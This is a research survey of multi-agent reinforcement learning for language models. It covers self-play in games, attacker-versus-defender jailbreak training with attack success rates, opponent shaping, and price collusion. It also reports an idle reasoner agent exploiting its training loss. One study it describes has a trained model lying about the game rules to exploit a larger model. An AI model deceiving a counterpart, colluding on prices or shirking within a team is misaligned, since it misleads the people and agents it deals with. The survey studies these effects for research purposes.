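Suppose successive versions of a rock-paper-scissors player choose one move 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, and the favourite changes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new version wins 66% of its games against the previous one and loses 17%. After three changes the player has returned to its original strategy, and its exploitability is 1.4 at every version.

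Testing against a fixed old version is no more reliable. Against the rock version, the player's win rate rises from 17% to 66% as it moves to paper, then falls back to 17% when it moves to scissors, so a report that ended at paper would show only the rise.

In SPIRAL, the model played against its own version from 16 steps earlier and won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that self-play keeps providing a suitable challenge. However, two nearly identical policies will win about equally often whether the model is improving slowly, not improving or cycling through the same strategies. Playing the final model against many earlier versions would reveal some cycles. Training a new opponent against the final model, as Savcı did for board games, would be a stronger test.

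### MARSHAL and the fixed Nash opponent

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game. They trained a specialist on each game and a generalist on all three, for 200 steps. Unlike SPIRAL, they used a divergence penalty with a weight of 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues estimate a separate advantage for each turn. They add up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtract the average of such sums for the same role. Subtracting an average reward m from every turn before adding would instead subtract nm from the total when n turns are left, so a game's length would affect its advantage. They also don't divide by a standard deviation, which avoids the distortion that GRPO's divisor can introduce.

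Performance in the competitive games was measured as the average return over 1,000 games against strong fixed opponents: tree-search programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, an exact Nash policy for Kuhn poker, and a close approximation to a Nash policy for Leduc, a larger poker game. Two specialists were also trained against a fixed opponent instead of by self-play. The table gives normalised returns for moving first and for moving second, with a single team score for Hanabi.

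| Training game and opponent | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.2 / 3.4 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 50.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe, tree search | 88.0 / 42.0 | 63.2 / 28.8 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 69.9 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 45.0 |
| Kuhn poker, Nash policy | 0.0 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 15.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |

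The model trained against tree search did better at tic-tac-toe, where its training opponent was also one of the test opponents, but worse in most other games. The model trained against the Nash policy did slightly worse than the self-play model even against that policy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fixed opponents lead to overfitting, which fits the tic-tac-toe results. But the zeros in every game except Kuhn poker look more like a failure to produce legal moves than poor strategy.

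Even a perfect result against a Nash policy wouldn't show that a model plays an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a first player holding the jack loses one chip on average against the equilibrium second player, either by betting as a bluff or by checking and then folding to any bet. A model that always bluffs with the jack therefore scores as well as one that bluffs at an equilibrium rate, at most one third of the time. An opponent that adapted would exploit the constant bluffing by always calling with the queen.

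A model trained against a fixed Nash policy has no incentive to bluff at the right rate, because every rate earns the same reward. Self-play supplies that incentive, since the opponent can learn to call more often, but it may also cause cycling. Testing against a fixed Nash policy likewise detects outright mistakes but not actions mixed in the wrong proportions. MARSHAL thus measured returns against fixed opponents and transfer to other tasks, not exploitability.

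The generalist improved on two games it had not trained on, by 28.7 percentage points on Leduc and 22.9 on a larger version of Hanabi. When Yuan and colleagues placed it in existing multi-agent systems, its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in a debate system and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative one. The largest single gain was 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, or three problems out of 30. An 8B model trained in the same way also improved in both systems.

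Removing the role-specific averages did less damage here than in SPIRAL. The Kuhn specialist's score in its own game fell by about three points in each role, while the tic-tac-toe specialist's first-mover score rose from 75.3 to 82.7. Most scores on unfamiliar games fell, and the Kuhn specialist's score on Leduc fell the most. In Hanabi, where both roles earn similar returns, the change had little effect. The divergence penalty and shorter training may have protected these models from the collapse seen in SPIRAL.

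### Rewarding a model for low exploitability

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a random payoff table for a zero-sum game and asked for both players' strategies. The reward was 1 minus the pair's exploitability divided by twice the range of payoffs. This is a single-agent problem, because the model writes one answer and a fixed formula scores it. The study can show whether a model learns to calculate equilibria, but not whether two models reach one by pursuing their own rewards.

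Nie and colleagues trained on tables with two or three actions per player, using either this reward with GRPO or supervised examples from an equilibrium solver. An answer counted as a success if its scaled exploitability was below 0.10. In matching pennies, two players that each show heads 60% of the time sit exactly at this limit. The percentages below count a table as solved if the best of four answers succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

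| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploitability reward | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Solver examples | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |

The runs with the exploitability reward varied widely, with success rates of 58%, 40% and 14% on the 5×5 tables. With only one answer per table, they averaged 21% on these tables, compared with 33% for solver examples.

Nie and colleagues describe three regimes. In "semantic lookup", the untrained model recalls the answers to famous games but fails on unnamed payoff tables. In "learned approximate computation", trained models handle larger tables than they trained on, and shuffling the rows and columns barely changes their scores. In "output-interface failure", which begins at around 12 actions per player, success almost disappears.

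Models trained on solver examples solved about 1% of ordinary 12×12 tables but 95% of 12×12 tables that were really 3×3 games padded with actions no sensible player would use, so long prompts don't explain that failure. Formatting was part of the problem, but models trained with a scratchpad for working gave valid answers on 93% of 12×12 tables and still solved only 4%, so at that size they mostly failed to find a good strategy.

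Nie and colleagues also prove that in one form of self-play, the model learns nothing from the game's rewards. Each answer contains strategies for both players and receives reward r as the row player and −r as the column player, and GRPO puts all these rewards in one group. The group's mean reward is zero, so the same text has advantages of r/σ and −r/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. The two updates cancel exactly, leaving only the pull towards the reference policy.

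The two advantages cancel because both rewards apply to the same text. Using separate averages for each role wouldn't fix this, because the advantages would still be equal and opposite. SPIRAL and MARSHAL avoid the problem because each role writes its own text in response to its own prompt.

### Attackers and defenders

Several groups have used competitive training to make models safer. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender model responds. The defender should refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones, and a judge model scores the result.

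Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles. They prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt:

1. Suppose that the defender's response to some prompt is unsafe and earns it −1, the lowest possible reward.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time. Since an equilibrium attacker does at least as well as that, the defender's equilibrium reward must be −1.
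3. But the defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0, so it wasn't playing a best response.

The proof assumes that the game is zero-sum and that refusing never earns a negative reward. In the rewards used for training, refusing a harmless request earns credit for harmlessness minus a penalty for needless refusal, so the second assumption holds only if the penalty is no larger than the credit. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge.

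The argument also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. If the defender samples its responses, the argument shows only that its expected reward is at least 0. A defender whose responses are unsafe a third of the time and earn 0.5 otherwise would meet that standard. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one.

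Their experiments measured how often attacks succeeded, whether the model still helped with harmless requests, and how varied the attacks were. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR, an automated attack that adapts to its target, and from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns. These attacks resemble a search for the attacker's best response, but they don't measure the exploitability of the training game, because they use different judges and, in X-Teaming's case, different rules.

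Training both the attacker and the defender through self-play helped. A defender trained only on fixed attacks soon looked almost perfectly safe during training, but 51.4% of unfamiliar adversarial prompts in one benchmark succeeded against it, compared with 27.2% after self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks in self-play.

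In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against both sharing weights between attacker and defender and using zero-sum rewards. They point out that a model that can write attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender, and that under zero-sum rewards an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead train two separate models at the same time and reward the attacker for making the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse.

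They also argue that their game has a unique equilibrium if policies are tabular and each has a divergence penalty. The defender sees the prompt before it responds, so it has one best response to each prompt, whatever the attacker's policy. The attacker then has one best response to that defender. This would rule out the cycles of matching pennies. However, in their argument, the defender's response can depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best response would again depend on the attacker's policy.

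For Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against their defender, compared with 37.2% against Liu, Jiang and colleagues' model. Ablations suggest that having a learning opponent was not the main reason for the low attack rates:

| Version | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 16.6 |
| Judge scores one response at a time instead of comparing two | 30.8 |
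| Current weights generate the training data, instead of averaged weights | 49.5 |

The large benefit of averaged weights is consistent with the way a slowly moving reference damps cycling in zero-sum games, but Paulus and colleagues didn't test for cycling. They measured attack success and general usefulness, not exploitability.

Other designs control how the two sides learn. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender moves towards a best response, then trains the attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate, since GRPO can't teach an attacker that always fails.

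*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which training an attacker model against a defender goes wrong. The attacker settles on a few strategies, and the defender loses its resistance to attacks it met earlier. The paper's method rewards the attacker for covering 120 combinations of risk category and attack style, and keeps retraining the defender on old attacks that worked. The paper reports better robustness to unfamiliar attacks, measured by attack success.

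One measure of forgetting is the current success rate of attacks that succeeded at an earlier step, minus their success rate at that step. A positive number means the defender has become more vulnerable to them. But this measure can miss a full cycle. If an attack always worked at first, stopped working after training, and later always worked again, the difference is zero. To detect the relapse, a developer would have to compare the current success rate with the lowest one reached in between.

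## What happens when language models are trained in social dilemmas?

Language models that train together in social dilemmas usually learn to be selfish, even if they start out cooperative. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if everyone does. In these experiments, training usually settles at or near an equilibrium of the rewards, but the designer wants a different equilibrium that would give every agent a higher reward. Some training methods reach that better outcome in most runs. The goal is reversed in pricing, where the public wants the agents to compete as sellers rather than cooperate.

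### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Piche and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although each agent would earn three times as much if both cooperated. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope of an agent's expected reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + q), which is always negative, so gradient learners reach mutual defection from every starting point. The game also has an exact potential, which is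 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. The convergence theorems for potential games therefore apply, but the agents converge to the outcome with the lowest total reward.

Repeating the game adds better equilibria. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after every round, then against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 on average, defecting once and then cooperating earns 29.3, and always defecting earns 14. No strategy earns more than 30, so two tit-for-tat players are at a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the chance of another round is at least two thirds. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives the general condition that players must care enough about the future and the game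 must have no known end. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nothing an agent does will change a partner that always defects.

When agents know which round is last, the cooperative equilibria disappear. Both agents defect in the last round because no later round is left to punish them. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *SODE* (2026) reports that, in practice, cooperation often collapses near the end of fixed-length games.

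Piche and colleagues trained agents on games of exactly ten rounds. In theory, tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in these games, because defecting in the last round raises an agent's total from 30 to 32. The fixed length seems to have made little difference, since they found the same results when the number of rounds was random.

### Three games and one result

The first of the three games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall it.

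In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 per piece to an agent, and both agents know both sets of values. Each agent requests a quantity of each kind, and if the requests exceed the supply, the agents get shares in proportion to their requests.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each agent receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. Ten coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both request coins. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. In a single round of either splitting game, an agent does best by asking for everything, whatever the other requests, because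 a larger request always brings a larger share.

Piche and colleagues used GRPO and self-play to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on these games, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down to that level. This cooperative starting point is common among language models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked newer models to write complete strategies for the game and found a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations.

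In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before settling into it, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. The trained agents asked for as much as possible of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

A short calculation suggests why reciprocity didn't keep the agents from defecting. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, one of them at random, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating lowers the random agent's immediate payoff by 1.5. The agent makes up this loss only if cooperating raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by at least 48 percentage points. If the partner reacts more weakly, the agent learns to defect.

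The greedy agents probably reached an equilibrium. Their average reward with each other was 27.5, exactly what two agents that always ask for everything would get. When they met agents that gave coins away, they earned 50.6, close to the 52.5 that an agent that always asks for everything could get. They evidently didn't return generosity, so a greedy agent playing another greedy agent couldn't have gained by conceding.

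Sharing weights between the players doesn't explain the result either. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used PPO to train two separate copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The copies ended at mutual defection in every run.

### Agents trained on the total reward

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which turns the dilemma into a shared-reward game. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 each when they played each other, almost the maximum of 50. But against a greedy agent, they earned 17.5 while the greedy agent earned 50.6.

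That is worse than the simplest cooperative strategy would do. An agent that asks for all the coins when it has the winning hand, and for none otherwise, would average 25 against a greedy partner. The cooperators had trained only with partners that had the same goal, so they hadn't learned to defend themselves. This may not matter to a designer who controls both agents, but for a designer who controls only one, the 49.9 depends entirely on which agent it is paired with.

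### How Advantage Alignment works

Opponent-shaping methods, unlike independent learning, take into account how an agent's actions affect what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA, simulates the partner's next update and differentiates through it. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA infeasible for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper method that changes only the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. For agent 1 in round t, the new value is

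C_t = A¹_t + βγ · A²_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

Here A¹_t is agent 1's own advantage, the only part that ordinary GRPO would use. A²_t is the partner's advantage in the same round, positive when the round went better than expected for the partner. The sum measures how much better or worse than expected agent 1 did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. The weight β sets the strength of the extra term.

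The extra term reinforces actions that help the partner if agent 1 has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has been doing badly, so agent 1 tends to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. For example, suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for its partner. If agent 1's advantages in the last two rounds were both +1, the sum is 1.71 and the extra term is about +1.54. The total is then about +0.54, so the update makes cooperation more likely. If the last two advantages were both −1, the total is about −2.54 and the update makes cooperation less likely.

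The formula follows in three steps from the assumptions that the partner learns to maximise its own return and that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the return it expects from that action.

1. Agent 1's behaviour affects the partner's expected returns and therefore the partner's policy. Agent 1's policy gradient gains a term for this influence.
2. That term multiplies agent 1's advantage in a round by the gradient of the partner's expected return from its action in that round. (This step drops the normalising part of the partner's policy.)
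3. Agent 1 can change that expected return only through what it does afterwards. Later actions that help the partner make the partner's earlier action more attractive, so they deserve credit if the earlier action was good for agent 1.

In Duque and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that the term Advantage Alignment adds is zero when both agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. In mutual defection, for example, every round goes as expected, so all the advantages are zero, and so is the added term. Advantage Alignment therefore leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium but changes which starting points and sequences of updates lead to it.

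### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues added two things to the method to use it with language models. They played several full games with the same random hands and item values and compared each game's return with the average return of the others, so that lucky deals weren't credited to the agent's play. They also drew the opponent from saved older versions of the agent half the time.

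Each game had eight training runs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average reward per round of the agent named first. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the agents trained on summed rewards. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents follow fixed rules.

| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5, 27.5 | 82.5, 82.5 |
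| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6, 41.6 | 109.8, 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134.0, 102.7 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned much more with each other than greedy agents did, and lost only a little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, they cooperated with each other and with a cooperator, and lost only the first round to a defector. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked about as well in that game, but not in the two splitting games.

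The averages combine runs that ended very differently. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Two runs of Split No-Comm also stayed at the greedy level, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the runs that did badly, the probabilities the model assigned to its own text during generation diverged from those used in the update, which made the updates unreliable. The models then often stopped following the required format. At least some of these failures therefore involved training breakdowns as well as poor equilibrium selection.

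Removing one component at a time, with three runs each, gave these average rewards:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same deal | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Older opponents made the difference in Split No-Comm, and the comparison between games with the same deal did so in Trust-and-Split, where luck and conversation make returns noisier. (That comparison has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which involves no luck.)

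When β was set too high, the method led agents to lower their own advantages, because the product of two negative numbers is also positive. When Piche and colleagues applied the settings for Qwen to Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs diverged after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the failure may be avoidable. They always paired trained agents from the same run number, so the results don't show whether agents from different runs would cooperate.

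Training requires the other agent's advantages, and calculating those requires knowing its rewards. A developer with both models can supply the rewards, but competing organisations might refuse to share them. Once trained, the agent no longer needs this information. All three games have two players, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more players, which sums the extra term over all the partners.

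### Training against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new Qwen model to earn as much as possible against it, to test how easily the agent could be exploited.

In Trust-and-Split, the learner began to beat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning, after about 50 steps, and the gap kept widening. The learner sometimes lied about the rules. For example, when it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B would give way. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also with little reasoning, the same pattern appeared after about 150 steps.

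The learner ended up cooperating when trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents. In the table of pairings for Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent earned 30.0 against these agents, while they earned 41.6 with each other. Greed was no longer the best response, so ordinary selfish training led to cooperation.

### Steering another agent's learning

Opponent shaping can also benefit one agent at the other's expense. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with a "shaper" trained using their ShapeLLM method. The two play five episodes of 20 rounds, and the ordinary learner updates its weights after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to maximise its total reward across them, and its prompt includes a running count of every outcome. It can therefore learn strategies that increase its reward only after the ordinary learner has changed.

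The games include Chicken and a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers each swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 3, and the other earns 1. If both swerve they earn 2 each, and if both go straight they lose 5 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Its partner |
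|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper earns 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper determined which equilibrium the pair reached. Two ordinary learners in Chicken always ended with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs. The shaper made its partner swerve. In the stag hunt, 90% of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, although neither equilibrium is risk-dominant with the payoffs used. Runs with a shaper ended with both hunting stag.

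In matching pennies and the standard prisoner's dilemma, training settled on outcomes that weren't equilibria, because the partner was far from its best response. It could have earned at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and 0 in matching pennies by choosing heads or tails at random. In matching pennies, the pair landed on two heads and two tails equally often, so the frequencies looked like equilibrium play, but the shaper was predicting nearly every move.

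Research on equilibrium selection has little direct evidence on how agents' starting behaviour affects the equilibrium they reach, but a control experiment in Chicken provides some. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a fuller record of the current episode, and that learner reached its preferred equilibrium in 80% of runs. They then changed the letters that stood for its opponent's actions, which altered how the opponent played before training. The better-informed learner now ended at its worse equilibrium in every run, so the initial behaviour, rather than the extra information, had determined the outcome.

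These results come from one small model that wrote a single letter per move, and the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. The results still show that an agent that keeps learning from its interactions can be worse off than one that never learns.

### Varied training partners

Ordinary independent learning can lead to cooperation if the training partners vary enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, not language models, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced. These agents learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only with each other, or that were told who their partner was, learned to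 defect.

The explanation has three steps, which Weis and colleagues tested separately. First, an agent that meets many strategies learns to adapt within a game. Second, this makes it open to extortion, in which its partner cooperates just enough to keep it cooperating and takes the larger share. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation.

This method needs no access to the partner's rewards, but nobody has yet shown that it works for fine-tuned language models. The closest evidence is discouraging, because agents became greedy in every run when Piche and colleagues kept the older opponents but removed the Advantage Alignment term. However, older versions of one agent are probably much less varied than strategies drawn at random.

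### Sellers that ought to compete

Two competing sellers also face a social dilemma. Together they earn the most by charging the price a monopolist would choose, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Their customers are better off when the sellers undercut each other. In the standard test market, where a unit costs 1 to supply, the equilibrium price in a single round is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

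The best-known results concern models that had instructions but no training in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly maximum when the prompt repeated the profit goal, but prices were lower when it mentioned the extra sales from a lower price. Each model kept notes for its next turn, and prices rose when the researchers replaced those notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2.

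Those experiments show how pretrained models behave, and leave open what training on profits would do. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, fine-tuned small models on the same kind of market, mainly Qwen3-0.6B with a version of GRPO. They distinguish high prices from a working cartel, in which sellers punish anyone who undercuts. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's reaction with the original. The table describes typical runs in which each trained agent met a copy of itself:

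| Training partner | Price | Profit compared with equilibrium | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Near equilibrium | About 1.05 times | None | No clear effect |
| A seller that copies its last price | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| A seller that often undercuts | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No, in 4 of 9 runs |

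The untrained model charged far more than a monopolist would, but self-play made the agents compete, and within 50 updates the price fell to about the equilibrium level. The same move toward equilibrium leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it benefits customers. But the agents had learned to add half a unit to the cost rather than to respond to the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the agents still added half a unit, which put their prices well below the new equilibrium.

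The other two kinds of agent charged the same high price for different reasons. Those trained against a price-copying seller had learned not to undercut, because the seller copied any cut, which reduced their profits. They had never needed to punish undercutting, so when two of them met, either could have gained by cutting its price. Their cartel-level profits therefore did not come from an equilibrium. Agents trained against an undercutting seller had learned to match its price, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. But cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, so those pairs weren't quite at an equilibrium either.

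This also weakens some of the evidence about prompted models. Fish and colleagues found that a seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model prompted to consider only the current period, and such a model has no reason to punish. In Tran and Yu's own shorter test, GPT-5.2 matched price cuts, but only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

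Fine-tuned models might still learn to collude more effectively. The undercutting seller would have stopped if the agent had answered with a costly price war, and an early price war would have earned the agent more than matching. But in each run the agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from. Tabular Q-learners, which are simpler programs that try every price, learned to wage the price war in 49 of 50 runs when given 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they learned it in only one of 50 runs. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) replicated earlier work in which such programs, learning from each other, sustained high prices and punished undercutting with price wars. Language models may therefore have reached competitive prices in self-play partly because they explored so little.

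## Do jointly trained agents exploit flaws in the reward?

Some jointly trained agents do exploit flaws in their rewards, but behaviour blamed on the reward sometimes has another cause. An agent that contributes nothing, for instance, may be responding to a reward for the wrong behaviour, to a shared reward it receives whether or not it contributes, or to a training loss that favours something the reward doesn't. The cause matters for convergence because if the reward itself favours the unwanted behaviour, that behaviour can be a true equilibrium, and better training methods will reach it more reliably.

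### Three explanations for one behaviour

Suppose that a planner and a solver finish training, and the solver now only copies what the planner wrote. Any of these faults could be responsible:

- The reward pays for copying. If a judge model gives extra marks when the two agents agree, a solver that copies earns more than one that works independently.
- The reward is indifferent to copying. Both agents earn 1 for a right answer, whoever found it. If the planner alone gets 75% of problems right and a working solver would raise this to 78%, sampling noise can easily hide the benefit of working. (Difference rewards, which pay each agent for what the team would lose without it, address this fault.)
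- The loss favours copying although the reward doesn't. Clipping, averaging and normalisation all change how much each sampled text counts. The group-wide statistics that Dr. MAS replaces with per-agent ones are an example.

To separate these explanations, a developer can hold the planner fixed and compare the reward the team earns when the solver copies with the reward it earns when the solver works. If copying earns more, the reward is flawed. If both earn about the same, the reward gives the solver no reason to work. If copying earns less but training still makes it more common, the loss is a likely cause, as are noise and poor exploration.

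### An idle reasoner

*ReMA* (2025) introduced two agents that solve mathematics problems together. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns until the meta-thinking agent declares the problem finished. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts, and the final answer determines a single advantage that applies to every turn.

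Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the trained reasoner often returned blank text or repeated what the planner had written. One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned blank text and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

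To measure how much each agent contributed, they blocked the model's attention to one agent's message, in every layer, and recorded how far the predictions for the next message changed. A small change means that the message had little influence. They did this for an untrained team, for a team trained with ReMA, and for a trained team whose prompts forbade empty or trivial replies. The last row of the table shows their full remedy:

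| Version | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Reasoner's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Far below the planner's |
| Trained, with corrective prompt | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but below the untrained level |
| Full remedy | 78.4 | Rises during training |

After training with ReMA, the team solved three fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500, a difference that could easily be chance. A team trained with the full remedy solved 20 more than the ReMA team. The influence measurements are better evidence of idleness than the small drop in accuracy. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

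Accuracy on the training problems might not have revealed the idle agent. *ReMA* reports that every version in one of its comparisons eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set. Training was less stable in Zhang and colleagues' own ReMA runs. The reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and training collapsed after about 20 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model.

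### What dividing by the number of turns does

ReMA's loss divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the exchange, T, so that long exchanges don't dominate training. If Z is a turn's update before this division, the turn contributes

g = Z / T

Zhang and colleagues compare a short exchange of T_S turns with a long one of T_L turns. Both begin the same way and earn the same reward. They prove that the short exchange contributes more per turn whenever

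‖Z_L‖ / ‖Z_S‖ < T_L / T_S

For example, if one exchange takes two turns and another takes four, and their updates are equally large before being divided by the number of turns, each turn of the shorter exchange counts twice as much. The reward itself does not weight turns by the length of the exchange. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the first 20 steps of training, exchanges with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than the rest, so a loss that favours short exchanges would also favour idle reasoners.

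However, the theorem concerns only the size of the updates. The loss reinforces the shorter of two correct exchanges more strongly. It also discourages the shorter of two wrong exchanges more strongly, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. If every exchange is either idle or active, and both kinds are right equally often, the two effects cancel on average because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

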